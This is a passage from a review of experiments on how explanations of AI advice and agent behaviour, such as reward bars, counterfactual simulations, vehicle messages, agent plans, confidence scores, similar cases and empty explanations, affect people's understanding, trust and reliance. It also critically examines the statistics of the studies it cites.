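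Some clinicians did this, usually to reduce the risk of complications. Clinicians changed their dose in 57% of 72 lung decisions and 47% of 72 liver decisions, mostly towards the AI's recommendation. The more they trusted a recommendation, the closer their final dose was to it (rank correlations of 0.59 for lung and 0.70 for liver). The study cannot show whether the forecasts improved decisions, because no group saw the recommendation without them and nobody knew which dose was right.

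In one liver case, a clinician noticed that the estimated chance of controlling the tumour was almost the same at every dose, and cut the dose from 7 to 4 gray per session, close to the AI's 4.2. This reason is doubtful because the estimates may have varied so little as a result of the training data. The tumour had been controlled in 95 of the 99 liver patients in that data, so the model had very few failures from which to learn when a dose is too low.

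## Explaining systems that act

A lender who gets AI advice makes the final decision on each loan. A system that acts on its own, such as a self-driving car or a software agent that books flights, makes a series of decisions, and each one affects the next. Its user may need to predict what it will do, approve a step or take over. Experiments on game-playing agents have mostly tested whether people understand the agent. Experiments on vehicles have measured how much people trust or accept the car, and an experiment on language-model agents also measured how often users overrode them.

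### Attention and expected reward in a game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested a form of feature contributions and a form of predicted consequences in the same experiment. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, it had to attack one of four objects, gaining points for damaging enemies and losing points for damage to itself or its allies.

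The agent had learned to play by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions many times and gradually improves its estimates of how much reward each action brings in the long run. It then picks the action with the highest estimate. Anderson and colleagues divided the reward into six types, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and trained a separate neural network to estimate each type:

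expected reward of an action = sum of the expected rewards of each type

For example, attacking a fort might be expected to gain 90 points from damage to enemies and lose 40 from later damage to allies, for a total of 50. Participants saw these parts displayed as bars for every available action.

The other explanation highlighted the objects that most affected the estimates. The researchers produced the highlights by changing one property of an object, such as its health, running the network again and recording the size of the change in expected reward. They did not record the direction of the change, so a brightly highlighted object could have counted for or against the action.

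The 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI, saw highlights, reward bars, both or neither. At each decision point they predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice and the explanation. At the end they described how the agent made decisions. The researchers gave these descriptions 25 points for each of four basic facts about the agent.

Participants who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The gap was about 23 points, or 0.74 standard deviations, as estimated from the published variances. Neither explanation on its own produced a significant improvement, but with about 31 people per group, a moderate effect could easily go undetected. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than people who had not (p = 0.01). The evidence that highlights helped was weaker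 (p = 0.09).

The reward bars also revealed a flaw in the agent. During training it had sometimes attacked its own allies at random, and its estimates still included penalties for such attacks, although it no longer made them. Only eight participants noticed this flaw, and all eight had seen the bars. The highlights seemed to help participants notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to destruction. Ten of the 15 who noticed this had seen the highlights.

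Being able to describe the agent did not reliably help people predict what it would do. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. At three decision points, participants with both explanations made the worst predictions and those with neither made the best. At one of these points, the agent attacked the weakest enemy. Participants without explanations could guess this from the screen, while some with both explanations tried to combine everything they had seen. The reward bars did help when the agent unexpectedly ignored an enemy tank that was threatening an ally.

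*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the fuller account of the experiment, reports that people who saw reward bars found the task more mentally demanding than people who saw only highlights. Participants with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues did not measure trust, and participants could not overrule the agent.

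Other early work gives reasons for caution about highlights. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man agent's moves equally well from highlighted images and plain screenshots. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that the explanations researchers base on such highlights are often subjective and impossible to disprove. They recommend using highlights to form hypotheses about an agent, then testing those hypotheses by changing the game.

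### Simulating the action not taken

A reward bar shows a total but not the events behind it. A simulation can show those events. Unlike lending records, it can also show the results of options not taken, because a developer can return an agent to the same situation and make it do something else.

The method of van der Waa and colleagues starts with a user's question, such as why the agent goes up and then right instead of right and then up. It produces an answer in four steps:

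1. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of the actions the user asked about, so that the agent now prefers them. The bonus shrinks with distance *d* from the current situation, by a factor of exp(-(*d*/σ)²). At a distance of σ, 37% of the bonus remains, and at 3σ almost none does. The agent therefore tries the user's suggestion and then returns to its usual way of choosing.
2. It simulates the original plan and the altered plan for the same number of steps.
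3. It translates the results into terms the user knows, such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster".
4. It removes the consequences that the two plans share and reports the rest.

If both routes pass through the forest but only the user's route ends in a trap, the explanation mentions the trap and leaves out the forest. Without an exact simulator, the method needs a learned model of how the world responds to actions, and any errors in that model will also appear in the explanation.

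Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which one better helped them understand the agent. People tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information. The game was so simple that the best next move was usually obvious, which may be why they saw little use in explanations of single moves. The survey measured preferences and did not test understanding or trust.

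*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) tested people's understanding of agents that drove a car on a simulated highway. Each video shows both what the agent did and what happens if it instead takes its second-best action and then drives normally for seven more steps. The method picks the situations where the estimated future reward at the end of the two paths differs most.

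Participants watched four situations for each of three agents and judged which of two goals, such as driving fast or changing lanes, mattered more to the agent. Each person saw one kind of explanation in the first study and all three kinds in the second.

| Explanation | Correct answers, first study (115 people) | Correct answers, second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None, only clips of the agent driving | 31% | Not tested |
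| Video of both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Video and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination clearly did best in both studies, while the video and the reward bars did not differ significantly from each other. Amitai and colleagues say the video and the bars each did better than guessing, which is hard to reconcile with the table, because guessing would get half of these two-way comparisons right.

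Participants did not seem to know which explanation had helped them. Their confidence and satisfaction hardly differed between explanations. In the second study, 57% ranked the video first and 53% ranked the combination last, although they had answered best with the combination. Some found it confusing. Amitai and colleagues did not ask about trust, but these ratings suggest that a popular explanation may not be informative.

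The method also has a technical weakness, because it changes only one action. A car that moves into the wrong lane can often move straight back, and then the two paths look almost the same.

Comparing two courses of action doesn't always help. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) reports that users often preferred a complete description of an agent's behaviour to a description of how it differed from an alternative. The complete description never led to worse results, at least when it was reasonably short. In *ACTER* (2024), 60 people in two groups tried to work out how an agent could have avoided a failure. Both groups saw which past action to change, but only one saw what the agent should have done instead. This extra information did not make people better at diagnosing or correcting failures. Following the long chains of events in the task may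 have been too hard for non-experts with either explanation.

### Messages from automated vehicles

People in a car have seconds to take in an explanation. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested short spoken messages on 64 students in a driving simulator. The students drove, but the car braked by itself to avoid collisions. About a second before braking, a voice said "Car is braking", "Obstacle ahead", both, or nothing.

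Drivers who heard about the obstacle accepted the system more, rating it 24.3 out of 40 for being intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable, compared with 21.4 from the other drivers (p < 0.05). Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" crossed the edge of the road most often, 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both messages. Koo and colleagues suggest that the braking message alone made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering. But this was the only one of six measures of safe driving that showed a difference, so the result needs replication.

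The paper also reports that hearing both messages made drivers more anxious, but this is doubtful because the published averages indicate less anxiety on the scale it describes.

"Obstacle ahead" explains the braking by describing the road rather than how the system works, and the driver can check it by looking up. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared information about the situation with a one-sentence reason for an AI's recommended course of action. Its 180 participants saw one of these, both, or neither.

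People agreed with the AI's recommendations equally whether they saw situation information or reasons. However, those who saw situation information over-relied on the AI less often and were better at identifying the conditions in which it made mistakes. The comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one because the data for two of the four groups came from earlier experiments.

The timing of an explanation also matters. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) put 32 people in a simulated, fully self-driving car. Each person tried four versions: no explanation, an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterwards, and an explanation followed by a request for approval. People trusted the car more and had a stronger preference for it when it explained its actions beforehand, but these explanations made no difference to anxiety or mental workload. They note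 that this fits earlier studies, one in which spoken explanations before an action raised trust, and another in which explanations given after the car asked the driver to take over improved people's sense of understanding but not their trust.

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of wrong explanations by showing 232 people videos of simulated drives in which the car always drove correctly. Each person saw nine drives in three versions that differed only in the explanation. The explanation was accurate in one version, gave the wrong reason for the car's action in another, and was wrong about both the action and the reason in the third.

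Wrong explanations lowered people's comfort with relying on the car, their preference for letting it drive and their confidence in its driving ability. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a dissertation that includes the experiment, reports that ratings were lowest when both the action and the reason were wrong. Comfort with relying on the car was middling to low even when the explanations were accurate.

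In this experiment, people lost confidence in a car that was driving well, which could lead to underreliance. On a real road this reaction might be sensible, because a car that misreports its own actions may have a fault that also affects its driving. The design may also have exaggerated the effect, since participants saw each drive three times and could compare the explanations. Participants also only said whether they would want to take control and could not actually do so.

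### Reviewing a language-model agent's plan

Language-model agents can present a plan before they act, which gives users time to find mistakes. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people use that time well. In the study, 248 people supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model much weaker than current ones.

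The researchers varied whether participants could edit the plan before the agent started, and whether they could approve each action, give feedback or replace the action with their own. Each participant had both kinds of control, only one, or neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

The plans for three tasks were sound and the other three had flaws. The trust figures below are for participants with no control.

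| Task | Plan quality (1 to 5) | Trusted the plan | Correct result, no control | Correct result, both kinds of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 22% |

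These participants trusted 87% of the sound plans and 86% of the flawed ones. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted any other plan. On average, 50% of judgements were calibrated, the same score a person would get by trusting every plan.

This measure is flawed because a plan's quality did not always determine its result. The plan for paying the credit card bill had flaws but usually worked, so many people who trusted it were right about the outcome but still counted as miscalibrated. The plan for the trip was sound, but the agent usually failed to carry it out. Even so, trust stayed between 79% and 94% while the share of correct results ranged from 0% to 98%.

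Giving people control did not significantly change their trust, measured by either questionnaire or calibration. It also did not significantly change overall accuracy, with correct results 54% of the time with no control and 56% with both kinds of control.

The currency task shows why control helped so little. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left out the second transaction. People who approved each action saw only the actions the agent proposed, so they were never asked to approve the missing transaction. Although the result was wrong every time, 56% of the people who had approved each action without being able to edit the plan still trusted it after the agent had finished, as did 52% of those with no control.

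Approval worked better when the agent proposed something visibly wrong. For the trip, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and approving actions raised the share of correct results from 3–6% to only 22–23%. But when people edited the plan for setting alarms, which was already sound, the share of correct results fell from 89–95% to 75–82%.

Inaction does not explain this result, since 114 of the 124 participants who could approve actions changed at least one. Together they replaced the agent's action with their own 445 times, or about three times for every five tasks. These totals include changes to correct actions, so they do not show that people were catching mistakes. Control also made the work more demanding and left people less confident. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

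The experiment shows that people judged these plans poorly, but not whether seeing a plan increases trust, because every participant saw one. Newer agents would probably succeed more often on the same tasks, but that would not make mistakes in a plausible plan any easier to spot.

Like the message "Car is braking", a plan lists actions without showing their results. He et al. suggest that an agent could first simulate the whole task, so that users could see the result before deciding whether to intervene. In the currency exchange, users would then see that only one of the two transactions had gone through. He et al. did not test this idea.

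## Feature contributions compared with other formats

The lending pilot could not show whether feature contributions help people catch mistakes, because its participants saw only global importance. Other experiments have compared feature contributions with no explanation, confidence scores, similar cases, counterfactuals or rules. Most recruited lay people online and gave them simple tasks, such as identifying birds or judging loan applications.

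### Confidence scores

A confidence score is an AI's estimate of the chance that its advice is right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested both confidence scores and feature contributions. Participants used eight details about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered, saw the AI's information and then chose between their answer and the AI's. After each of the 40 cases, they learned whether they and the AI had been right.

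The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of AI confidence, from 50–60% to 90–100%. The AI's confidence scores closely matched its accuracy, so it was right on about 75% of the cases, the average of the bands' midpoints.

In the main experiment, the half of the 72 participants who saw confidence scores chose the AI's answer more often than the others did (p = 0.035), mainly when its confidence was above 80%. Participants without scores chose it at about the same rate whatever its confidence. The scores therefore improved calibration, even for participants who had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's answer, but they did not make the final decisions more accurate.

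The participants' own accuracy explains why. When a question has two possible answers and the user and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose that at some level of confidence the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the user in a share *h*, and both in a share *b*. Only the AI is right in *a* - *b* of cases, and only the user in *h* - *b*. Switching to the AI in every disagreement therefore changes the user's accuracy by:

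(*a* - *b*) - (*h* - *b*) = *a* - *h*

Participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, so on average they would have done best by always switching to its answer. A low confidence score gave them a reason to keep their own answer, even though that answer was still more likely to be wrong than the AI's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores could improve decisions when people know things that the AI does not.

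Their test of feature contributions was much smaller. It compared nine people who saw contributions with nine who had seen confidence scores and nine who had seen neither. People with contributions switched about as often as people with no explanation (p = 0.66), and they did not switch more when the AI was more confident. But with groups of nine, a difference must be about 1.4 standard deviations for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so this result is weak evidence that contributions have no effect.

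In principle, participants could have judged the AI's confidence from the feature contributions. Some bars counted towards a prediction of high income and others towards one of low income, so nearly equal totals meant low confidence. But adding up the bars takes more effort than reading that the AI is right "8 times out of 10".

Confidence scores can also mislead people when they don't match the AI's accuracy on the cases people see. In the loan experiment by Cau and Spano, 240 of the 288 participants received AI advice, always with a confidence score. The AI was right on two of the four high-confidence loans and three of the four low-confidence loans. The figures below are averages of the published results for each loan.

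| AI's confidence | Advice | Number of loans | Participants who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Right | 2 | 87.9% |
| High | Wrong | 2 | 79.2% |
| Low | Right | 3 | 57.2% |
| Low | Wrong | 1 | 72.1% |

Participants followed 76.8% of the wrong advice but only 69.5% of the right advice. They made the right decision 52% of the time, and would have been right 62.5% of the time if they had always followed the AI. With only eight loans, a single application can change these averages considerably. High confidence still clearly increased agreement, although for these loans it was a poor guide to whether the advice was right.

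### Similar cases

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared feature contributions with similar cases. In a two-step design, 274 participants identified birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. The AI was right on only seven of the 12.

Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw highlights on the parts of the photograph that contributed most to the suggestion, the two most similar photographs from the AI's training data, or those two photographs with highlights added.

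| | No explanation | Feature contributions | Similar cases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong first answer when the advice was right | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Gave up a right first answer when the advice was wrong | 11.2% | 16.3% | 20.7% | 27.3% |
| Difference between the two rates (points) | 29.9 | 16.8 | 28.3 | 23.1 |
| Final accuracy | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |

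The researchers pooled the two groups that saw similar photographs. These participants accepted corrections that were right more often than people who saw only feature contributions, by 0.3 to 32.9 points (99% confidence interval). They also gave up right answers more often than people who saw no explanation, by 1.0 to 24.6 points (95% confidence interval).

Casolin and colleagues interpret the first result as better reliance on the AI and the second as worse reliance on oneself. A simpler interpretation is that similar cases made people more willing to switch in general. Compared with no explanation, similar cases alone raised switching by 7.9 points when the advice was right and 9.5 points when it was wrong, so participants were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Feature contributions did worse than no explanation on both rates, but neither difference was significant.

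These results need confirmation, because the researchers chose the comparisons after collecting the data. They also entered 50% for any participant whose rate they could not calculate, which pulls the averages across participants towards 50%.

A second part of the experiment suggests why similar cases can be persuasive. Participants saw only the explanation for a new photograph and guessed which species the AI had suggested. When the AI was wrong and both similar photographs showed the species it had suggested, participants guessed its answer 33.6 points more often from the photographs than from highlights. The photographs made the AI's answer clear by showing two real examples of the wrong species, which someone trying to identify the bird could take as evidence for that answer.

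Other comparisons conflict. Cau and Spano cite a 2023 stock-trading study by Cau and other colleagues, in which people followed wrong but confident advice more often with examples than with feature contributions or rules. They also cite an income-prediction study by Chen and colleagues (2023), in which feature contributions were the format that tended to increase overreliance. According to Casolin and colleagues, an image-classification study by Humer and colleagues found that examples helped people identify wrong advice.

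Differences in the examples may account for some of this. Chen and colleagues labelled each example, but Casolin and colleagues left the labels out so that the examples would not contain more information than the highlights. A label can warn a user, for instance by showing that the AI misjudged a similar case. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing the same examples with and without labels.

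### Counterfactuals

*AI Trust* (de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues, 2023) compared feature contributions with counterfactuals in a game about wild mushrooms. The 211 participants in the analysis decided whether to eat or avoid each of 12 mushrooms with advice from a strong AI (96% accurate in testing), and another 12 with advice from a weak one (60%). After each decision, they learned whether it had been a good one.

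| | No explanation | Feature contributions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, averaged over both AIs (0 to 7) | 4.50 | 4.98 | 4.60 |
| Agreement with the strong AI | 84% | 93% | 84% |
| Agreement with the weak AI | 84% | 75% | 81% |

People who saw feature contributions gave higher trust ratings than either of the other groups on a questionnaire about eight qualities, such as reliability and competence. A single direct question about trust showed the same pattern, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10). Counterfactuals made no clear difference to trust.

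People who saw feature contributions agreed with the strong AI 18 points more often than with the weak one, while people without explanations agreed equally often with both. Contributions therefore made people more responsive to the quality of the system. They also raised trust ratings by a similar amount for both AIs. De Brito Duarte and colleagues conclude that explanations seem to cause overreliance on a weak system, but the participants' behaviour does not support this.

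Agreeing less with the weak AI may not have improved people's decisions. It helps only if people reject mostly the AI's mistakes, and the researchers did not report agreement with right and wrong advice separately. If the weak AI was right 60% of the time in the game, and people rejected its right and wrong advice at the same rate, they would have been 57% accurate at 84% agreement and 55% accurate at 75%.

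Counterfactuals had a small and uncertain effect in *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023). The 380 participants estimated the rent for six flats they were supposedly subletting, saw an AI's recommended price and then gave a final price. Some also saw a sentence naming the features behind the recommendation, and others saw a counterfactual.

The AI was fake, and its recommendation was always the participant's own estimate, raised or lowered by a random 10% to 20%. Because the advice was neither right nor wrong, the experiment could measure only how persuasive the explanations were.

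Trust ratings did not differ between the groups (p = 0.46), and neither explanation had a significant effect on the weight of advice across all six flats. The researchers then analysed recommendations to raise and lower the price separately. For recommendations to lower it, the average weight of advice was 0.69 without an explanation, 0.73 with the features and 0.78 with counterfactuals. Only the difference between counterfactuals and no explanation was significant (p = 0.02), and it would not have been significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The researchers excluded more than half of the 798 people who finished the survey, mostly for failing control questions, which left groups of unequal size.

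Cau and Spano report a more promising result for loans. They write in their abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy and increased reliance on right advice, but this claim comes from later, exploratory analyses of how each format worked with right and wrong advice. In the main analysis, accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups, including the one with no AI.

The coefficients from those analyses seem to support a different benefit, which is that counterfactuals helped people reject wrong advice without making them less likely to follow right advice. Counterfactuals increased the log-odds of a right decision by an estimated 0.87 when the advice was wrong and by 0.03 (0.87 - 0.84) when it was right. This benefit needs to be tested in a new experiment. The comparison also appears to be with people who saw no AI advice, so it does not show that counterfactuals worked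 better than other formats.

Lay people seem to find counterfactuals harder to understand than feature contributions. Participants in the loan experiment rated counterfactuals as less understandable (p = 0.015), and players of the mushroom game reported understanding the AI better with contributions (4.70 out of 7) than with counterfactuals (3.99). However, ease of understanding may be a poor guide to usefulness. Cau and Spano cite a 2025 study by Chae and colleagues in which counterfactuals improved performance even though people found them less satisfying and less clear.

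### Rules

Fewer studies have tested rules. In the loan experiment, each rule came with its precision (how reliably its conditions led to the same advice) and its coverage (the share of applications that met those conditions). Twelve participants described the rules as useful and easy to understand, while twelve complained that the rules lacked clarity or reasons. Accuracy with rules did not differ significantly from accuracy with any other format.

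Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined part of the loan data with data from a hiring experiment, for a total of 242 people. They compared feature contributions with "model-centric" explanations, which were rules in the loan experiment and summaries of the AI's general behaviour in the hiring experiment.

When the advice was right, the odds that people followed it were 1.46 times as high with feature contributions as with a rule or summary (p = 0.03). For example, if 50% followed it with a rule or summary, about 59% would follow it with contributions. Contributions may increase agreement with advice in general, including wrong advice. The reanalysis could not rule this out because it examined wrong advice only when the AI's confidence was low.

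The result is also weak evidence about rules alone, because the analysis pooled them with the hiring summaries. A rule that applies to this applicant and a few similar ones is more like feature contributions than like a description of the whole model.

### Opposing effects within one format

An average effect close to zero can hide two opposite effects that cancel out. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for such effects in a two-step experiment with 200 people. Participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, and about half saw feature contributions with the AI's advice. Nobody learned which answers were right.

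People who saw feature contributions found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome. People who trusted its competence more, or held it more responsible, also gave up right answers for wrong advice more often. But among people with similar levels of trust and similar views about the AI's responsibility, those who found it more transparent made this mistake less often.

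The total effect of transparency is the sum of these paths:

total effect = direct effect + effect through trust + effect through responsibility

Hypothetical effects of -0.30, +0.20 and +0.15 add up to +0.05. An experiment that measured only the total would find almost no effect, even though the explanation both helped people check the advice and made them less careful.

Matschak and colleagues found no comparable pattern for correct advice. If they are right, designers should try to keep the direct benefit of explanations while preventing the rise in trust. But the researchers randomized only the explanation. They measured trust and responsibility after the 12 decisions, so people who had often followed the AI may have reported more trust to be consistent with their own choices. A stronger test would change trust separately, for example by giving some participants an unflattering description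 of the AI's record.

The mistakes were also unusually easy to spot. The model was 98% accurate in testing, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to produce clear errors. Explanations may do less to help people detect an AI's ordinary mistakes.

### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | Comparison | AI's accuracy | Trust ratings | Following advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, income, 72 people | Confidence scores and none | 75% | Not measured | More switching when confidence was high |
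| Zhang and colleagues, income, 18 people | Contributions and none | 75% | Not measured | No clear difference |
| Casolin and colleagues, birds, 274 people | Similar cases and none or contributions | 58% | Not reported | More switching to right advice than with contributions, and to wrong advice than with none |
| de Brito Duarte and colleagues, mushrooms, 211 people | Contributions and none | 96% or 60% | Higher | More agreement with the strong AI, less with the weak one |
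| de Brito Duarte and colleagues, same people | Counterfactuals and none | 96% or 60% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance*, rents, 380 people | Counterfactuals and none | No right answer | No clear difference | More movement towards price cuts only |
| Cau and Spano, loans, 288 people | Contributions, examples, rules, counterfactuals and none | 62.5% | Not measured | No significant difference in accuracy |
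| Matschak and colleagues, cars, 200 people | Contributions and none | 98% before added errors | Higher with perceived transparency | Opposing effects on switching to wrong advice |

Some of these conflicts come from the choice of measure. In the mushroom game, the clearest case, the same people gave the weak AI higher trust ratings when it showed contributions but agreed with it less, so using only a questionnaire would have led to the opposite conclusion from measuring only agreement. The level of risk also affected ratings and behaviour differently. When two poisonous mushrooms were enough to end the game, players trusted the weak AI less than when the penalty was milder (3.68 compared with 4.41) but agreed with it almost as often (79% compared with 81%).

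In the mushroom game, every player used both a weak AI and a more accurate one, and the effect of the explanation on agreement depended strongly on which AI they were using (p < 0.001). The researchers suggest that the weak AI's feature contributions revealed its uncertainty. They had trained it on data in which 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong, so its contributions may also have looked implausible. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities from the effect of accuracy, because the two AIs produced different explanations.

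An explanation can also look more helpful than it is when the AI is much more accurate than the user. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which the AI was 87% accurate and people alone were 51% accurate. Explanations made participants accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, and their decisions improved.

People's knowledge of the task is a plausible explanation, but it has less direct support. Cau and Spano describe a study in which Wang and Yin (2022) compared feature contributions, global importance, similar cases and counterfactuals as explanations for predictions of whether offenders would reoffend. When people knew something about the task, contributions did the most to help them understand the AI, recognise its uncertainty and calibrate their trust. Casolin and colleagues also report that, in Wang and Yin's work,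 contributions helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, while examples did not.

Feature contributions help users check advice only if they have some idea of what should matter. A person who knows nothing about mushrooms cannot tell whether a model is giving too much weight to smell. But people who know more about a task may also differ in other ways, such as how much effort they put in. To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers would have to teach a random half of the participants about the task and then compare the formats in both halves.

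Zhang and colleagues came closest to doing this. They told half of the participants in their main experiment that the AI did not know people's marital status, which the participants could see. This did not change how often participants switched (p = 0.79). But the AI was almost as accurate without that detail (83% compared with 84%), so the extra knowledge gave participants little advantage. The test also used confidence scores, not feature contributions.

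Examples can sway even knowledgeable people. In the bird experiment, the differences between similar cases and feature contributions appeared only among people whose first answers were at least as accurate as the AI's, although the evidence for this was weak. Casolin and colleagues also cite a study by Morrison and colleagues in which bird experts were especially likely to be misled when the AI supported a wrong answer with examples that matched it. Experts may see more resemblances between two birds and so find the examples more convincing.

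In the loan experiment, how much people enjoyed effortful thought made no significant difference to the accuracy of their decisions with explanations (p = 0.78). Psychologists call this trait "need for cognition" and measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." People who scored above and below the median also found the task equally demanding.

In the reanalysis by Cau and Spano, feature contributions seemed to reduce overreliance among people with a low need for cognition and increase it among people with a high need (p = 0.041), but only when the advice was wrong and the AI's confidence was low. This is surprising, since people who enjoy thinking might be expected to benefit more from an explanation. They may find reasons in it to justify the advice. But the result rests on only 133 decisions, partly from the same loan experiment, and the p-value is close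 enough to the usual threshold that the result could easily be chance.

Several other differences between the experiments might explain the conflict, but their effects remain untested. Mushroom players received feedback after every decision and could learn which AI was weak, while participants judging birds and cars received none. Participants saw loan applicants' details and the AI's advice together, whereas those judging birds answered before seeing the advice. The loan experiment also showed a confidence score in every AI group, which may have left less for explanations to add, although the effects of the formats did not differ significantly between high and low confidence. An experiment that varied feedback, the timing of advice and the explanation format independently could show how much each matters.

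## Wrong, random and empty explanations

Comparing feature contributions, similar cases and counterfactuals cannot show whether people respond to the information in an explanation or just to having one, because these explanations differ in both content and appearance. Other experiments keep the appearance the same and change the content. For example, a lender who gets the advice "do not lend" could also see the real contribution of the credit score, a random number, or the sentence "The algorithm took the credit score into account", which adds nothing.

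If people treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, a random or empty explanation should raise agreement about as much as a real one. If they instead rely on the information in it, an empty explanation should raise agreement no more than giving no explanation, and a nonsensical one should make them doubt the advice.

A false explanation that supports wrong advice is harder to interpret, because agreement rises whether people believe the explanation or are swayed by how it looks. A lender who follows advice based on a clerical error may have read "credit score -0.25" and believed it, or may have followed the advice because the display looked professional.

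### Empty explanations

Research on empty explanations goes back to a 1978 experiment by psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, which Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

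Eiband and colleagues looked for the same effect in software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as a request for the mother's age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account". The third was told what the algorithm calculated from these details and how certain the result was.

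| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The algorithm provides truthful information" (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Empty explanations seemed to produce most of the trust that real explanations did, and the same level of agreement. But each group had only ten people, so even the difference between zero and four people choosing the salad could be due to chance (p = 0.09 by Fisher's exact test).

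The empty explanations also had some content. One promised that users would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". All four people in the empty-explanation group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. The promise may have persuaded them, and the group without explanations presumably never saw it.

Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews one experiment in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In another, they reduced uncertainty and increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. In a study of content moderation, they made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. People may therefore give a person, but not a machine, credit for offering even a poor reason.

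People also learn less from empty explanations than from explanations they can act on. In the chess experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction*, people who received empty explanations did significantly worse on tests.

### Random and unconvincing explanations

Users may notice that an explanation is random, because it can point to details that obviously don't matter. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) combined faithful, random or no explanations with classifiers that were 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. Neither faithful nor random explanations raised trust ratings for any of the classifiers.

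The researchers inferred trust and mistrust from whether participants changed their own labels after seeing the classifier's. With the 76% classifier, participants given faithful explanations showed the most trust, and those given random ones showed the most mistrust. With the 3% classifier, which was obviously bad, explanations made no difference.

Explanations lowered trust ratings for the best classifier, even when they were faithful. The researchers suggest that people expect an algorithm to reason like a human. A faithful explanation can disappoint them because a model may rely on statistical patterns that make little sense to them.

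In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) similarly found that participants significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, no matter how accurate they had seen it to be. Passengers in Kaufman and colleagues' simulated drives reacted in much the same way when the car drove correctly but gave wrong explanations.

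People in these experiments evidently looked at the explanations, which counts against the idea that any explanation makes an AI look competent. But they may have used the explanations to judge the whole system rather than each piece of advice. People who do this can rely too little on a model that reasons strangely but well, and too much on a weak model that gives sensible-looking reasons.

### Explanations from another model

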